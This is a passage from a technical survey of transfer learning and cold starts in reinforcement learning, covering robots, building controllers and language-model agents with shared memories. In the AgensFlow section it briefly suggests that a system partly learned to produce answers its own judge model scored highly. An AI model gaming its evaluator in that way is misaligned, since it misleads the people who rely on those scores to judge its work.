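In pole balancing, all methods performed about the same, and sharing sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Differences were also small in a grid game where teams hunt prey. In Half Field Offense, a simulated football game with three attackers against two defenders, the sharing agents scored about twice as often over the last 5,000 of 20,000 episodes as agents without transfer. They exchanged 100 transitions every 400 episodes, and each receiver got about 4,500 in total.

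Castagna's (2025) thesis, also titled *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds a more realistic test in which four agents directed 200 simulated taxis, each agent responsible for one zone of Manhattan. The taxis served slightly fewer requests with each of the three transfer methods than with no transfer. The advice method did worst, although its experts had trained in the same zones. The test did not measure how fast the agents learned, so it could have missed a shorter cold start.

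In the thesis, the best amount to share also depended on the task. Sharing 5,000 transitions per exchange instead of 500 helped in pole balancing but hurt in the hunting game. Castagna's explanation is that much of the hunters' experience comes from states where little happens whatever they do, so a large batch consists mostly of such states.

### Joining a group late

In these experiments, the agents that share transitions start learning at the same time. A building controller that joins an established group faces a different problem, because the others have already learned much more. It can copy one of their policies, request advice from them or fill its replay buffer with their recorded transitions.

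Copying gives a jumpstart if the buildings are alike, and advice can give one too. In the football game, agents advised by a trained jury scored far more goals from early in training than agents without transfer. After about 7,000 episodes, the advised agents' results only fluctuated, and by the end the agents without transfer had closed most of the gap. In pole balancing, the advised agents led for the first 1,200 episodes and then stopped improving. An adviser that shortens the cold start can therefore hold back final performance unless its influence fades.

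When buildings share records, someone has to choose which ones a new building's controller should learn from. Nineteen buildings with two years of logs hold about 1.3 million transitions, while the new building adds 96 a day. SUPER's selection rule looks unsuitable here because the transitions that surprise an experienced controller are rare events such as a broken sensor, and a new controller first needs data from ordinary mornings. Focused sharing and the uncertainty gap fit better because they select the experience the new controller lacks.

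SEAC has a different problem with agents that join late, because their importance weights can become very large. For example, an experienced controller might choose full power only 1% of the time in a state where an untrained one chooses it a third of the time. The importance weight for that action would be about 33, far outside the range that kept training stable when all the agents learned together.

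### Sharing weights between sites: federated reinforcement learning

Building owners may refuse to hand over records that show when people come and go. Federated reinforcement learning keeps the records on site. Each site trains a copy of a common network on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. The usual rule, federated averaging, weights each site by its amount of data:

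θ = Σ (nₖ / n) · θₖ

Here θₖ are the weights from site k, nₖ is its number of transitions and n is the total. For the small heating network, the 18 KB of weights take more bandwidth than a day of transitions, so the reason to send weights instead is privacy. This protects privacy only partly, since *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can reconstruct training images from shared gradients. Sites can add noise to what they send, which reduces accuracy, or encrypt it so that the server sees only the sum, which takes more computation.

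A site that joins late downloads the average and starts learning from it. Whether this gives a jumpstart depends on how alike the sites are. Suppose two sites store their Q-values in tables and hold equal amounts of data. In a given state, site A's Q-values are 8 for half power and 6 for full power, and site B's are 4 for half power and 7 for full power. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the common controller picks full power, which is wrong for site A.

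The newcomer can hardly correct such an error through the average, because its 96 transitions have a weight of less than 0.01% against the others' 1.3 million. It should therefore fine-tune its own copy after the download, with the usual risk that performance drops at first.

### Pooled data from many kinds of robot

Robotics laboratories have instead pooled their raw recordings. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that released its dataset in 2023, combined more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot. Policies trained on the dataset learn by imitating the recorded actions, without rewards, so this is not strictly reinforcement learning. It is still the largest test of whether one robot's experience helps a robot with a different body.

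The collaboration trained a model called RT-1-X on the pool. At laboratories with small datasets, its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. At laboratories that already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did not beat a model trained on that data alone, and only a larger model gained from the pool. This matches the bounds of Chai and colleagues, in which source data becomes less useful as target data accumulates.

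The robots share only a rough action format. Most actions describe a movement of the gripper, but the same numbers can produce different motions on different arms. SUPER's condition that the environment treats all agents alike does not hold, and the model has to infer from the camera images which robot it controls.

Octo, a policy released in 2024, was trained on 800,000 of the pooled episodes. To test it on robots that join late, its developers fine-tuned it on six new set-ups, some with sensors or action formats absent from the pool, using about 100 demonstrations each. It succeeded in 72% of trials on average, against 20% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. π0.5, the 2025 model in the fruit experiments of Shi and colleagues, also learned from several types of robot.

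## Cold starts in language-model agents

A language model can also act as a policy. It reads text, such as an instruction and the results of its earlier commands and tool requests, and writes an answer, a command or a request to use a tool. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or piece of a word. These models have already been trained on huge amounts of text, so they rarely start as badly as a randomly initialized network. They still have cold starts in subjects their training text barely covered and in tasks that require an unfamiliar way of working.

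Engineers can respond by training the model further, or by leaving its weights alone and giving it written lessons from other agents.

### Why reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt fails

Suppose a company wants a language model to read a heating system's fault log and name the broken part. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward and an advantage:

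advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes tokens more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. If one of eight answers is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The table shows how often this happens when the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly.

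| Chance that one answer is right | Questions out of 1,000 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 |
| 1% | 77 |
| 20% | 832 |
| 50% | 992 |

Real questions vary in difficulty, so training can start with the easy ones if there are any. In *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where GRPO training could not get started. They trained a model that handles both images and text to write short reports on chest X-rays, and scored it by how many of its words matched the radiologist's report. GRPO increased the score only from 0.116 to 0.118. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct reports, raised it to 0.340, so the model could learn the task, but not from its own attempts.

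### A short round of supervised examples

The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. This supervised round is itself often called a "cold start." The examples can supply missing knowledge, as with the X-rays, or teach a format that the model would almost never produce by chance.

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses supervised training to teach models a format before reinforcement learning. The models solve long problems in several rounds. In each round, the model reads the question and its own last summary, reasons further, and writes either the final answer or a new summary enclosed in special markers. A model that had never seen these markers would be unlikely to produce them, so reinforcement learning would have few if any summaries to improve.

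Yan and colleagues made the examples by cutting existing reasoning texts into pieces of at most 6,000 tokens and having another model summarize each piece. After the supervised round, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 44.1% on four tests, against 41.7% for the version that reasoned in one long text. For a model with 4 billion weights, the averages were 53.7% and 53.8%, so the new format lowered average scores by at most 0.1 percentage points.

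In a further test, Yan and colleagues replaced the smaller model's summaries with ones written by the other model. After the supervised round alone, this raised the smaller model's score on the AIME24 mathematics competition from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%. The supervised examples taught the model to write summaries, and reinforcement learning then taught it to write summaries it could use.

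### What the supervised round can damage

In other experiments the supervised round did considerable harm. In the X-ray study, Yan and colleagues tried supervised rounds of 0.1 epoch and 1 epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), each followed by reinforcement learning. They measured the effect on the target task and on MMMU, a general test of questions about images from many subjects. They repeated the experiment with image captions, scored by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

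| Training | X-ray reports: word match | MMMU afterwards | Captions: CIDEr | MMMU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 0.512 | 0.226 | 0.512 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.118 | 0.504 | 0.319 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 epoch of examples first | 0.272 | 0.474 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 1 epoch of examples first | 0.338 | 0.431 | 0.992 | 0.452 |
| Shrinking answer prefixes (RCPA) | 0.334 | 0.501 | 0.981 | 0.528 |

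A tenth of an epoch of caption training on the X-rays, about 540 images, gave 70% of the improvement over reinforcement learning alone that a full epoch gave, with about half the drop in MMMU score. A full epoch also cut the model's score on a test of following instructions from 0.62 to 0.30. Yan and colleagues call the loss of general ability irreversible, but their experiment shows only that later reinforcement learning did not reverse it. A method that rehearses the old skills might do better, as in the control tasks of Wołczyk and colleagues.

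The last row of the table is their own method, which replaces the separate supervised round. At the start of the first phase of training, the model receives the whole correct answer and only has to end it. Midway through the phase, it sees the first half and writes the rest, and by the end it writes everything. Early attempts therefore earn rewards often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and the handover is gradual, as in Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning. The method matched a full supervised epoch on the target tasks, while its MMMU score stayed within about 0.02 of the starting value. Each training step took 56% longer than with GRPO, and the method needs a written correct answer to every question.

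Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, found a different problem. Their agents answer questions about large images by zooming in on one region after another. None of the four models they tried wrote the zoom commands reliably, so each needed a round of supervised training. The table gives the average accuracy over six tests, in per cent.

| Model | Untrained, no zooming | After the supervised round | Then rewarded for right answers | Then rewarded for right answers and good searching |
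|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.1 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 40.2 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.1 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 47.8 |

The supervised round lowered performance by 3.0 to 8.7 points. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only right answers, so a lucky guess earned as much as a careful search. Two of the four models still performed worse than their untrained versions afterward, so for them the whole procedure resulted in negative transfer.

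Chen and colleagues fixed this by recording how people searched the images for 1,104 of the training questions. A separate model compares the agent's search with the person's and scores it from 0 to 1, and this score multiplies the reward for a right answer. All four models trained this way beat their untrained versions. When Chen and colleagues paired each question with the recording for a different one, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 28.6%, so the gain depended on the recordings. A wrong answer still earns zero however good the search was, so a model that never answers correctly can't learn from this reward and still needs the supervised round.

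The three studies suggest that the damage depends on how much the examples differ from what the model already produces. The InftyThink+ examples contained the kind of reasoning the model already produced, with summaries added. The X-ray reports and captions were short texts in a narrow style, and copying them weakened the model's other skills. An engineer who needs a round of supervised training should start with a small fraction of an epoch and test the model on its old tasks before adding more.

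### Whether reasoning trained in one subject helps in another

If reinforcement learning in one subject improved a model's reasoning in general, it would shorten the cold start in others. Yan and colleagues tested this in their InftyThink+ experiments by running reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then evaluating the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the gains from reinforcement learning in percentage points, with the mathematics gain averaged over three tests.

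| Model and way of reasoning | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, one long text | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 billion weights, rounds with summaries | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 4 billion weights, one long text | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 billion weights, rounds with summaries | 5.3 | 4.3 |

Some of the improvement carried over in every case, but the share varied from 6% to 82%. It was far higher for the models that reasoned in rounds, possibly because summarising is useful in any subject. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain. When Yan and colleagues also rewarded the smaller model for finishing in fewer rounds, its science score still rose by 3.2 points, although its science answers became about a quarter shorter than before reinforcement learning.

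These results come from small models and a single science test. The questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the smaller model started at only 29% to 32%. Science questions also resemble mathematics problems in that careful calculation helps with both.

The vision-language study is less encouraging. Training with answer prefixes on geometry problems raised the model's CIDEr score on geometry from 0.27 to 2.28, but its score on MMMU, which tests a broader range of questions, stayed at 0.512. Practice in one subject can improve how a model works through a problem, but it can't supply facts the model never learned, so the fault-log assistant would still have to learn what the new building's error codes mean.

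### Sharing written lessons while the weights stay fixed

Agents can also learn from each other without any change to the model's weights. The software stores short written lessons and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. The agents share these lessons instead of the raw transitions that other agents exchange. Because the weights stay fixed, the agents avoid the drop in performance that often follows the start of fine-tuning. However, a lesson that was right for one agent may be wrong for another, and a prompt has room for only a few lessons.

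Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, built a system that separates what is true of one place from what is true in general. They tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean cloth on a countertop. It works in four steps:

1. Local records. After each episode, an agent adds its observations, actions and results to its own memory, and extracts workflows, conditions for actions and common failures. For each of these records it counts the episodes that supported it and those that contradicted it, with at most one vote per episode.
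2. Abstraction. The software replaces particular things with roles and removes details of the place. "Fill the kettle, then heat it" becomes a procedure for any suitable object, while the kettle's location stays in the agent's own memory.
3. Promotion. The software adds up the votes for identical abstract records from all agents, and copies a record into the shared memory if its votes are convincing enough.
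4. Retrieval. Before every action, it scores the records by how well they fit the current situation, the stage of the task and the goal. It drops those that contradict what the agent observes, and keeps at most five of the agent's own records and five shared ones.

### How many successes make a lesson reliable

The promotion step has to compare records with different numbers of votes. A record with 4 successes in 4 trials has a perfect rate, but one with 18 in 20 has much more evidence behind it. MemCo scores each record by the lower end of a confidence interval for its true success rate, known as the Wilson lower bound:

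W = [n₊ + z²/2 − z · √(n₊n₋/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

Here n₊ is the number of supporting episodes, n₋ the number of contradicting ones and n their sum. The constant z is 1.645 for a one-sided level of 5%, so z² is 2.71. With 4 supporting episodes and no contradicting ones, n₊n₋ is zero and the formula reduces to 4 / (4 + 2.71), or 0.60. With 18 supporting and 2 contradicting, it gives (18 + 1.35 − 1.645 × √(1.8 + 0.68)) / 22.71, or 0.74, so the longer record ranks higher despite its two contradicting episodes. MemCo promotes records that score at least 0.35.

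| Supporting | Contradicting | Success rate | Wilson lower bound | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 18 | 2 | 90% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.33 | No |
| 11 | 9 | 55% | 0.37 | Yes |

The threshold keeps out lessons from a single lucky episode, but it admits a lesson after two successes, and even a lesson that failed in 9 of 20 episodes. The 5% level also assumes independent votes, which an agent repeating the same routine in the same kitchen doesn't provide.

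### MemCo on familiar and unseen layouts

Liao and colleagues had four agents collect experience, then froze the memories and tested the agents on other tasks, some in familiar room layouts and others in unseen ones. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. G-Memory is an earlier shared-memory system.

| Model | Layouts | No stored memory | G-Memory | MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
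| Qwen3-4B | Familiar | 60.3 | 62.2 | 84.2 |
| | Unseen | 46.3 | 53.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Familiar | 28.6 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| | Unseen | 35.7 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Familiar | 79.7 | 86.7 | 96.6 |
| | Unseen | 79.7 | 87.2 | 97.5 |

With the two Qwen models, MemCo's performance in unseen layouts was close to or better than its performance in familiar ones. With GPT-4o mini, it did about as well as G-Memory. Across these tests and two other benchmarks, on fact-checking and formal planning, MemCo had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons.

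Tests with parts of the system removed help explain the gain. In unseen layouts, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 79.7% of tasks with no memory, 89.6% with only the agent's own memory, 97.1% with only the shared memory and 97.9% with both. The agent's own memory therefore added about ten points, and adding shared memory to it brought another eight.

The Wilson bound itself mattered less. Replacing it with the plain success rate lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in familiar layouts and 1.4 in unseen ones, and increased the shared memory from 426 records to 736. Raising the threshold until only 294 records remained hardly changed the results. How the software selects records for the prompt had a larger effect. A version that always inserted five records of each kind did 10.7 points worse in familiar layouts and 16.1 worse in unseen ones.

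Liao and colleagues acknowledge that MemCo has nothing to promote without early episodes, so the first agents in a new kind of task get no help from it.

### XferAgent: combining an agent's own results with those of others

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shares lessons between agents that run on different software. Each lesson has a success or failure label and a record of how tasks turned out when it was in an agent's prompt. When a new lesson closely resembles two stored ones, the system merges it with the closer one only if that match is clearly better, and otherwise keeps it separate.

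An agent that has rarely used a lesson relies on the results of the others:

score = (own successes + κ × the others' score) / (own uses + κ)

The constant κ sets how much weight the others' results receive. If κ = 4, the others' score for a lesson is 0.75, and the agent has used the lesson once and failed, the combined score is (0 + 3) / 5 = 0.6, so the agent may still choose it. After 16 uses with 4 successes, the score is (4 + 3) / 20 = 0.35. The agent's own evidence gradually replaces the others' evidence, as Chai and colleagues recommend for source data in general.

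Li and colleagues tested XferAgent on GAIA, a set of questions that require multi-step research and tool use. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, XferAgent answered 157 of 301 questions correctly, compared with 145 without memory. The other five memory systems did worse than no memory, with 126 to 143 correct answers. Irrelevant advice in a prompt can evidently hurt performance even when the model's weights don't change.

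XferAgent's own gains were small. It solved 6 more GAIA questions with a Qwen model than the model solved without memory, and 2 more out of 60 on a programming test. On ALFWorld it succeeded on 88.7% of tasks, against 84.7% with no memory and 88.3% for two rival systems. Li and colleagues' sensitivity tests suggest how noisy such results are. Some changes of settings had no effect on which lessons reached the prompt, yet accuracy on 45 questions still varied by up to 11 points. Since noise usually shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the same variation would be about 4 points on 301 questions, as large as the gain with Luna.

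The shared lessons appear to have mattered more than the agent's own. With Luna, accuracy was 50.8% using only shared lessons and 46.8% using only the agent's own, the latter lower than with no memory. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent's local experience contributes more, but these figures don't support that.

In another test, accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40.4% with two agents to 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each agent learned from 20 questions, so eight agents together had four times as much experience as two. The improvement could therefore come from having more agents, more practice, or both.

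### ShareMem: sharing procedures but not preferences

Another difficulty is that lessons from other people's assistants can contain those people's personal preferences. For example, one employee's procedure for testing code may suit everyone in a company even if that employee's naming style does not. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system designed for this problem. Its shared lessons describe how to do a task and which preferences to look up, but the preferences themselves come only from the user's own store.

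Hu and colleagues tested shared lessons on recorded website tasks divided among 20 simulated users. At first, no user had any experience of the websites in their own test tasks. With one Qwen model, agents got 36.9% of steps right with no memory, 43.1% with their own user's lessons and 47.2% when shared lessons were added. They then divided the same training tasks differently, so that users had more experience of the websites they would meet.

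| Test tasks whose website the user already had experience of | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

Sharing helped exactly where the agent had a cold start, and stopped helping once the agent had its own experience.

The quality of the shared lessons also mattered. The lessons in this test came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with recordings of agents' own attempts, the success rate fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. This 4.4-point difference is enough to cancel the 4.1 points that sharing had gained. Agents in a truly new domain have only their own attempts to learn from, so the main result probably overstates how much sharing would help them. Accepting only the most successful attempts might help, but it leaves the memory almost empty for longer.

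Hu and colleagues also tried sharing all users' preferences, each labelled with its owner. On a coding test, three of the four models did worse than with the current user's preferences alone, though one by only 0.25 points. An audit of failed outputs found cases where the agent had applied another user's preferences although the prompt told it not to.

### Transferred rules and routing habits that started badly

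*REINS* (Cui, Liu et al., 2026) uses a language model to write driving rules. A car has to decide within milliseconds, but a query to the model takes more than a second. The planner therefore looks up stored rules and queries the model only when none fits well enough. Before storing a new rule, it checks in a learned simulation that the rule's action would be safe.

The planner started with 88 prewritten rules on a simulated highway. It needed the model for 70% of decisions in the first 250 of 1,000 episodes and for 13% in the last 250, by which time it had 145 rules. In deliberately difficult traffic, collisions occurred in 5.7% of the final episodes, compared with 9.6% when the original 88 rules were frozen.

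Cui and colleagues then gave the planner rules derived only from drone recordings of real German motorways and roundabouts, and returned it to the simulator. Although both domains involve driving and share the same variables and five actions, the planner at first had to query the model for 86% of decisions. After 1,000 episodes, its collision rate came within 0.5 to 1.1 points of the original planner's if it kept learning, but it did not catch up if the transferred rules stayed frozen. An engineer who moves a rule memory to a new domain should therefore plan for many slow queries at first, and for a safe fallback action while the planner waits.

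*AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) transfers a record of which steps to take. For each type of task, the system decides which language model to use and whether to search, plan or check the answer. It keeps a table of the average reward for every choice and favours choices that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Koenigstein trained it on questions about failures in computer networks and other distributed systems, then used that table as the starting point for questions about security warnings.

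The language model that supplied the reward during training was also the first judge of the answers. Over the last three of eight passes through the tasks, the warm-started system averaged 0.761, and a system that started from nothing averaged 0.709. When Koenigstein had three models from different companies score the same answers, the averages were 0.829 and 0.817, so the gain shrank from 0.052 to 0.012. One possible reason is that the warm-started system had partly learned to produce answers that the first judge scored highly.

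The three judges also scored the warm-started system 0.041 lower in each of the first two passes, so the jumpstart from transfer was negative. In later passes the difference varied between −0.017 and 0.051, which makes an average gain of 0.012 hard to distinguish from chance. Transfer reduced computation more clearly. The warm-started system used about 21% fewer tokens over the whole run, probably because it had already tried many of the options a new system has to test.

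## Recognising harmful transfer and falling back

Koenigstein's warm-started system scored below a fresh one for two passes and then roughly matched it. An engineer who judged it after two passes would have called the transfer harmful. In another system, the same early deficit could be permanent, so engineers need ways to tell a temporary setback from lasting harm, and a fallback if the harm lasts.

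### Four causes of a bad start

The most useful comparison is with a fresh learner, which trains on the same task from random weights.

| Cause | Transferred learner | Fresh learner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing dip | Drops, then recovers | Reaches the same level later | Wait, with a fallback ready |
| Negative transfer | Stays below the fresh learner | Learns the task | Use a fresh network or another source |
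| Plasticity loss | Learns poorly whatever the task | Learns the task | Reset some or all of the network |
| Hard task | Fails | Also fails | Get more data or change the reward |

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn as training continues, and it can happen within a single task. Suggested causes include shifting learning targets and overfitting to the earliest data. An engineer can distinguish it from negative transfer by changing the source domain. If a network fails at a task after training in one domain but learns it after equally long training in another, a general decline is unlikely to explain the failure.

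Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, measure the size of the effect on a simulated robot arm that learns one task after another. They compare average success rates over the whole of training:

forward transfer = (A − A_scratch) / (1 − A_scratch)

If the fresh learner averages 0.6 and the transferred one 0.4, forward transfer is −0.5. If the fresh learner averages 0.9 instead, forward transfer is −5. Because the measure can't exceed 1 but can fall far below −1, one easy task can dominate an average over many.

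### A task that becomes unlearnable after another

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) found a case of harmful transfer that neither a temporary dip nor a hard task can explain. They used Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks from which Continual World also draws. SAC and PPO both learned push-wall, in which the arm has to push an object around a wall, from scratch within 3 million steps, with success rates of roughly 80% or more. When the same networks first spent 3 million steps on a sweeping task, sweep-into, both algorithms failed completely at push-wall. This was plain fine-tuning, with no retention penalty holding the weights in place.

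The networks then did much better on a third task, closing a window, which is evidence against a general loss of plasticity. The usual indicators of plasticity loss disagreed. Many neurons had become dormant, with output near zero, and the networks' internal features had become less varied, but two other indicators, based on the weights and on the curvature of the loss, suggested no loss of plasticity. Ahn and colleagues also tried four remedies, such as resetting only the dormant neurons, but success at push-wall stayed far below that of a fresh network with each of them.

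Researchers don't agree on the terminology, and some count negative transfer as one cause of plasticity loss. Whichever terms are used, remedies for plasticity loss in general did not fix negative transfer.

To see how common such cases are, Ahn and colleagues picked 24 tasks that a fresh network can learn, sorted them into 8 groups by name and trained networks on one task and then another. With 39 pairings of groups, 10 seeds and 2 algorithms, this took 780 runs. PPO generally suffered more than SAC. With SAC, the harm depended on the kind of task and on the order:

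- Plate-sliding tasks rarely caused harm or suffered it.
- Pushing tasks did little harm when they came first, but the network often learned them badly when they came second.
- Sweeping tasks both caused harm and suffered it.

Good transfer from one building to another is therefore weak evidence about transfer in the opposite direction. Transfer was also often harmful in a smaller set of tests in a second simulator, and the harm was again worse with PPO.

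Wołczyk and colleagues had found less negative transfer with SAC in Continual World, with only a few fairly small cases among all ordered pairs of their ten tasks. Their tasks included no sweeping, and each had its own output layer, so a new task did not inherit the old task's outputs. Either difference could explain why the results differ, but neither study tests which one does.

### Reset and Distill, and what it costs

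Starting each task with new random weights did work for Ahn and colleagues. Resetting alone would erase what the network learned on earlier tasks, so their method, Reset and Distill, keeps two policy networks. The online actor learns the current task, and the offline actor stores everything learned so far.

1. Give the online actor and its critic new random weights.
2. Train them on the new task with an ordinary algorithm such as SAC or PPO.
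3. Run the trained online actor and record what it does, for up to a million steps.
4. Train the offline actor to imitate these recordings, together with stored examples from earlier tasks.
5. Add 10,000 of the new examples to the store and return to step 1 for the next task.

Step 4 minimises the sum of two imitation terms:

loss = Σ KL(π_online ‖ π_offline) over the new recordings + Σ KL(π_offline ‖ π_old) over the stored examples

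The table shows results on a sequence of eight tasks that Ahn and colleagues chose for its harmful pairs. Transfer is the success rate just after training on a task minus the success rate when training on it from scratch. Forgetting is the drop in success rate on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence.

| Method | Transfer, SAC | Transfer, PPO | Forgetting, SAC | Forgetting, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
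| Fine-tuning | −0.500 | −0.624 | 0.504 | 0.331 |
| Fine-tuning while imitating old behaviour | −0.513 | −0.608 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.041 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

Imitating old behaviour, the retention method that worked well against forgetting, also protected performance on the old tasks here, but it did not help with the new ones. Adding a retention penalty may therefore not fix a policy that fails in a new building.

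Reset and Distill has near-zero transfer because it starts every task from scratch. As Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, this means it can't gain anything from earlier tasks either, so each new domain brings a full cold start. The recordings also take a long time to make. A million steps would take a heating controller more than 28 years, and success rates fell when Ahn and colleagues made the recordings shorter. The store of old examples can be small, since cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000 per task made no noticeable difference. An engineer who needs a policy for only one new building can stop after step 2.

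The reset also has to be complete. An older method, Progress & Compress, lets the network for the new task use features from the old network. When Ahn and colleagues combined this link with a reset, the new network again had difficulty learning push-wall.

### Corrections learned on too few tasks

*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the source covers, instead of discarding it as a reset does. The experiments started from a frozen robot policy that solved about 23% of episodes on 18 simulated tasks. A small network, the editor, learned by reinforcement learning to correct the policy's actions on other tasks, and was then tested on these 18 without further training.

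They tried three kinds of editor. The first outputs a whole action and pays a penalty for departing from the frozen policy. The second adds a correction to the policy's action, with the same penalty. The third adds a correction of limited size, without a penalty. The table gives success rates on the 18 tasks. The figures in brackets are the share of all episodes in which the frozen policy succeeded alone but failed with the editor.

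| Editor | 2 source tasks | 16 source tasks | 112 source tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole action, penalty | 5.4% (21.6%) | 40.3% (8.4%) | 57.6% (6.2%) |
| Correction, penalty | 19.7% (14.2%) | 45.1% (6.7%) | 53.7% (4.9%) |
| Correction, limited size | 1.0% (22.8%) | 23.1% (16.5%) | 50.0% (10.2%) |

With two source tasks, the first recipe cut success from 23.0% to 5.4%. Chance explains little of this drop, since only 2.0% of episodes went from success to failure between two runs of the frozen policy alone. The harm did not show on the source tasks, where the two-task editors succeeded in 87% to 94% of episodes, against 18% for the frozen policy.

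Differences in training time can't explain the gain from more tasks, because the 112-task editors had already reached 44% to 53% after about 51,000 updates, while the two-task editors trained for 250,000.

The editors mostly did harm on tasks that the frozen policy already did well. The 112-task editors added 31 to 42 percentage points on tasks that the frozen policy solved at most 7% of the time. The size-limited editor lost 2 points on average on tasks that the frozen policy solved at least half the time. Success at placing wine on a cabinet fell from 55% to between 22% and 24% with two of the three editors. Average success can rise while a task that used to work gets worse, so the engineer should check the previously successful tasks separately.

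Halving the 112-task editors' corrections reduced harm for all three recipes and raised success by 3 to 9 points. It was not enough for an editor with only four source tasks, which had cut success on 12 other tasks in a second simulator from 71% to 25%. In a follow-up test, halving that editor's corrections lowered the share of harmed episodes only from 48% to 41%.

Huang and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, tested the effect of breadth in only one simulator, and mostly relied on one long training run per recipe. When they trained the editors further on a single new task, starting from the 112-task weights roughly halved the critic's loss, but two of the three recipes learned no faster than from fresh weights. This side result matters for monitoring because a low TD error was a poor guide to performance, as in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

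### Selecting sources by how well they predict target data

More sources help only if enough of them resemble the target. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, simulated a target with five possible sources. Two resembled it closely, one less so, and two overrated an action that was rare in the target data. Each task supplied the same number of steps. The table shows in how many of 30 runs a policy scored more than 0.010 below one trained on target data alone.

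| Steps per task | 30 | 50 | 80 | 120 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sources | 18 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 8 |
| Selected sources | 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The selection rule hides part of the target data, predicts its learning targets with and without a given source, and computes L, the gain in the log-probability of the hidden values. It also computes D, which measures how differently the two datasets cover states and actions. With n steps per task, the rule keeps the source if

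−0.62 + 0.6 × L − 0.08 × n × D ≥ 0

Suppose n = 50 and D = 0.1. A source with L = 2 scores −0.62 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.18 and stays. A source with L = 1 scores −0.42 and drops out. Because the score starts at −0.62, a source stays only if the other terms raise its score enough.

A final check compares the target-only model with one that uses all the selected sources together, and the learner returns to the target-only model if the sources don't improve prediction. The learner fell back on target data in 10 of 30 runs at 30 steps, 3 at 50 steps, 1 at 80 steps and none after that. These counts include runs in which no source passed the first rule.

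Selection reduced the harm without removing it, partly because more accurate Q-values don't always produce a better policy. At 50 and 80 steps, the selected sources lowered the error in the Q-values by about 20% compared with target data alone, but the resulting policies still scored slightly worse on average. Guo therefore does not promise that the check protects the return in a small sample. The rule also needs enough target data. It kept both of the closest sources in 13% of runs at 30 steps and in 90% at 170.

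### Choosing pessimistically when there is no target data

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, address the case of several sources and no target data. They assume only that each source's dynamics differ from the target's by at most a known distance Γ. For each source, their method computes a policy's value under the worst dynamics within that distance. Because the target's dynamics are also within that distance, the computed value can't exceed the policy's true value in the target.

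A lower bound of this kind also limits the loss. Let V(π) be a policy's true value in the target, f(π) the lower bound, π* the best policy and π_f the policy with the highest lower bound. Then

V(π*) − V(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π*)

The first step holds because f never exceeds V, and the second because π_f has the highest f. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which f underestimates the best policy's value, so a tighter lower bound gives a better guarantee.

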